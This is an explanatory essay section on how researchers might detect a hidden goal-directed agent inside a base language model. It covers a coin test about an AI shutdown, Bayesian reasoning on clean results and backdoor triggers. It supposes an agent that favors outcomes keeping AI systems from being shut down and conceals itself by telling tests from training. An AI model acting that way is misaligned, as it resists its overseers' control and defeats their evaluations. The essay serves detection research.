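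### What a hidden agent would look like

The clearest sign of an inner agent in a base model would be deviations that favor the same goal across unrelated texts, whoever the characters are. Researchers could look for them with a version of the coin test. They could write news reports, letters and game transcripts in which a fair coin decides whether a company shuts down an AI system, then read off the model's probabilities for each result. A plain predictor should stay near 50%, while an agent acting to protect AI systems would give a higher probability to the result that kept them running.

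If a language model's predictions seemed to show a preference, researchers would still have to rule out a simulated character or a familiar plot as the source. Coins in fiction often land the way the story needs, for example, so 50% isn't always the best prediction. A character or plot would be a less likely explanation if the preference persisted after researchers removed stories about AI from the training data. Researchers could also find evidence inside the network, if a preference there stayed the same for every character and altering it changed the model's predictions.

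Finding none of this would be weak evidence against an instrumental predictor, because such an agent predicts accurately on purpose. Suppose someone puts the chance that a base model contains such an agent at 1%, and the agent would reveal itself in 1% of tests. If the tests are independent, ten clean results lower that estimate only to about 0.9%. In practice they would lower it less, since an agent that mistakes one test for training will probably mistake the others too. Ten clean results would practically rule out an agent that revealed itself in 90% of independent tests.

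A clumsy agent would be easier to catch, and researchers could look inside the network without the agent's cooperation. But they would need to know what to look for, or find an input that made the agent act. The researchers who planted dormant behaviors in language models could activate them because they had chosen the triggers.
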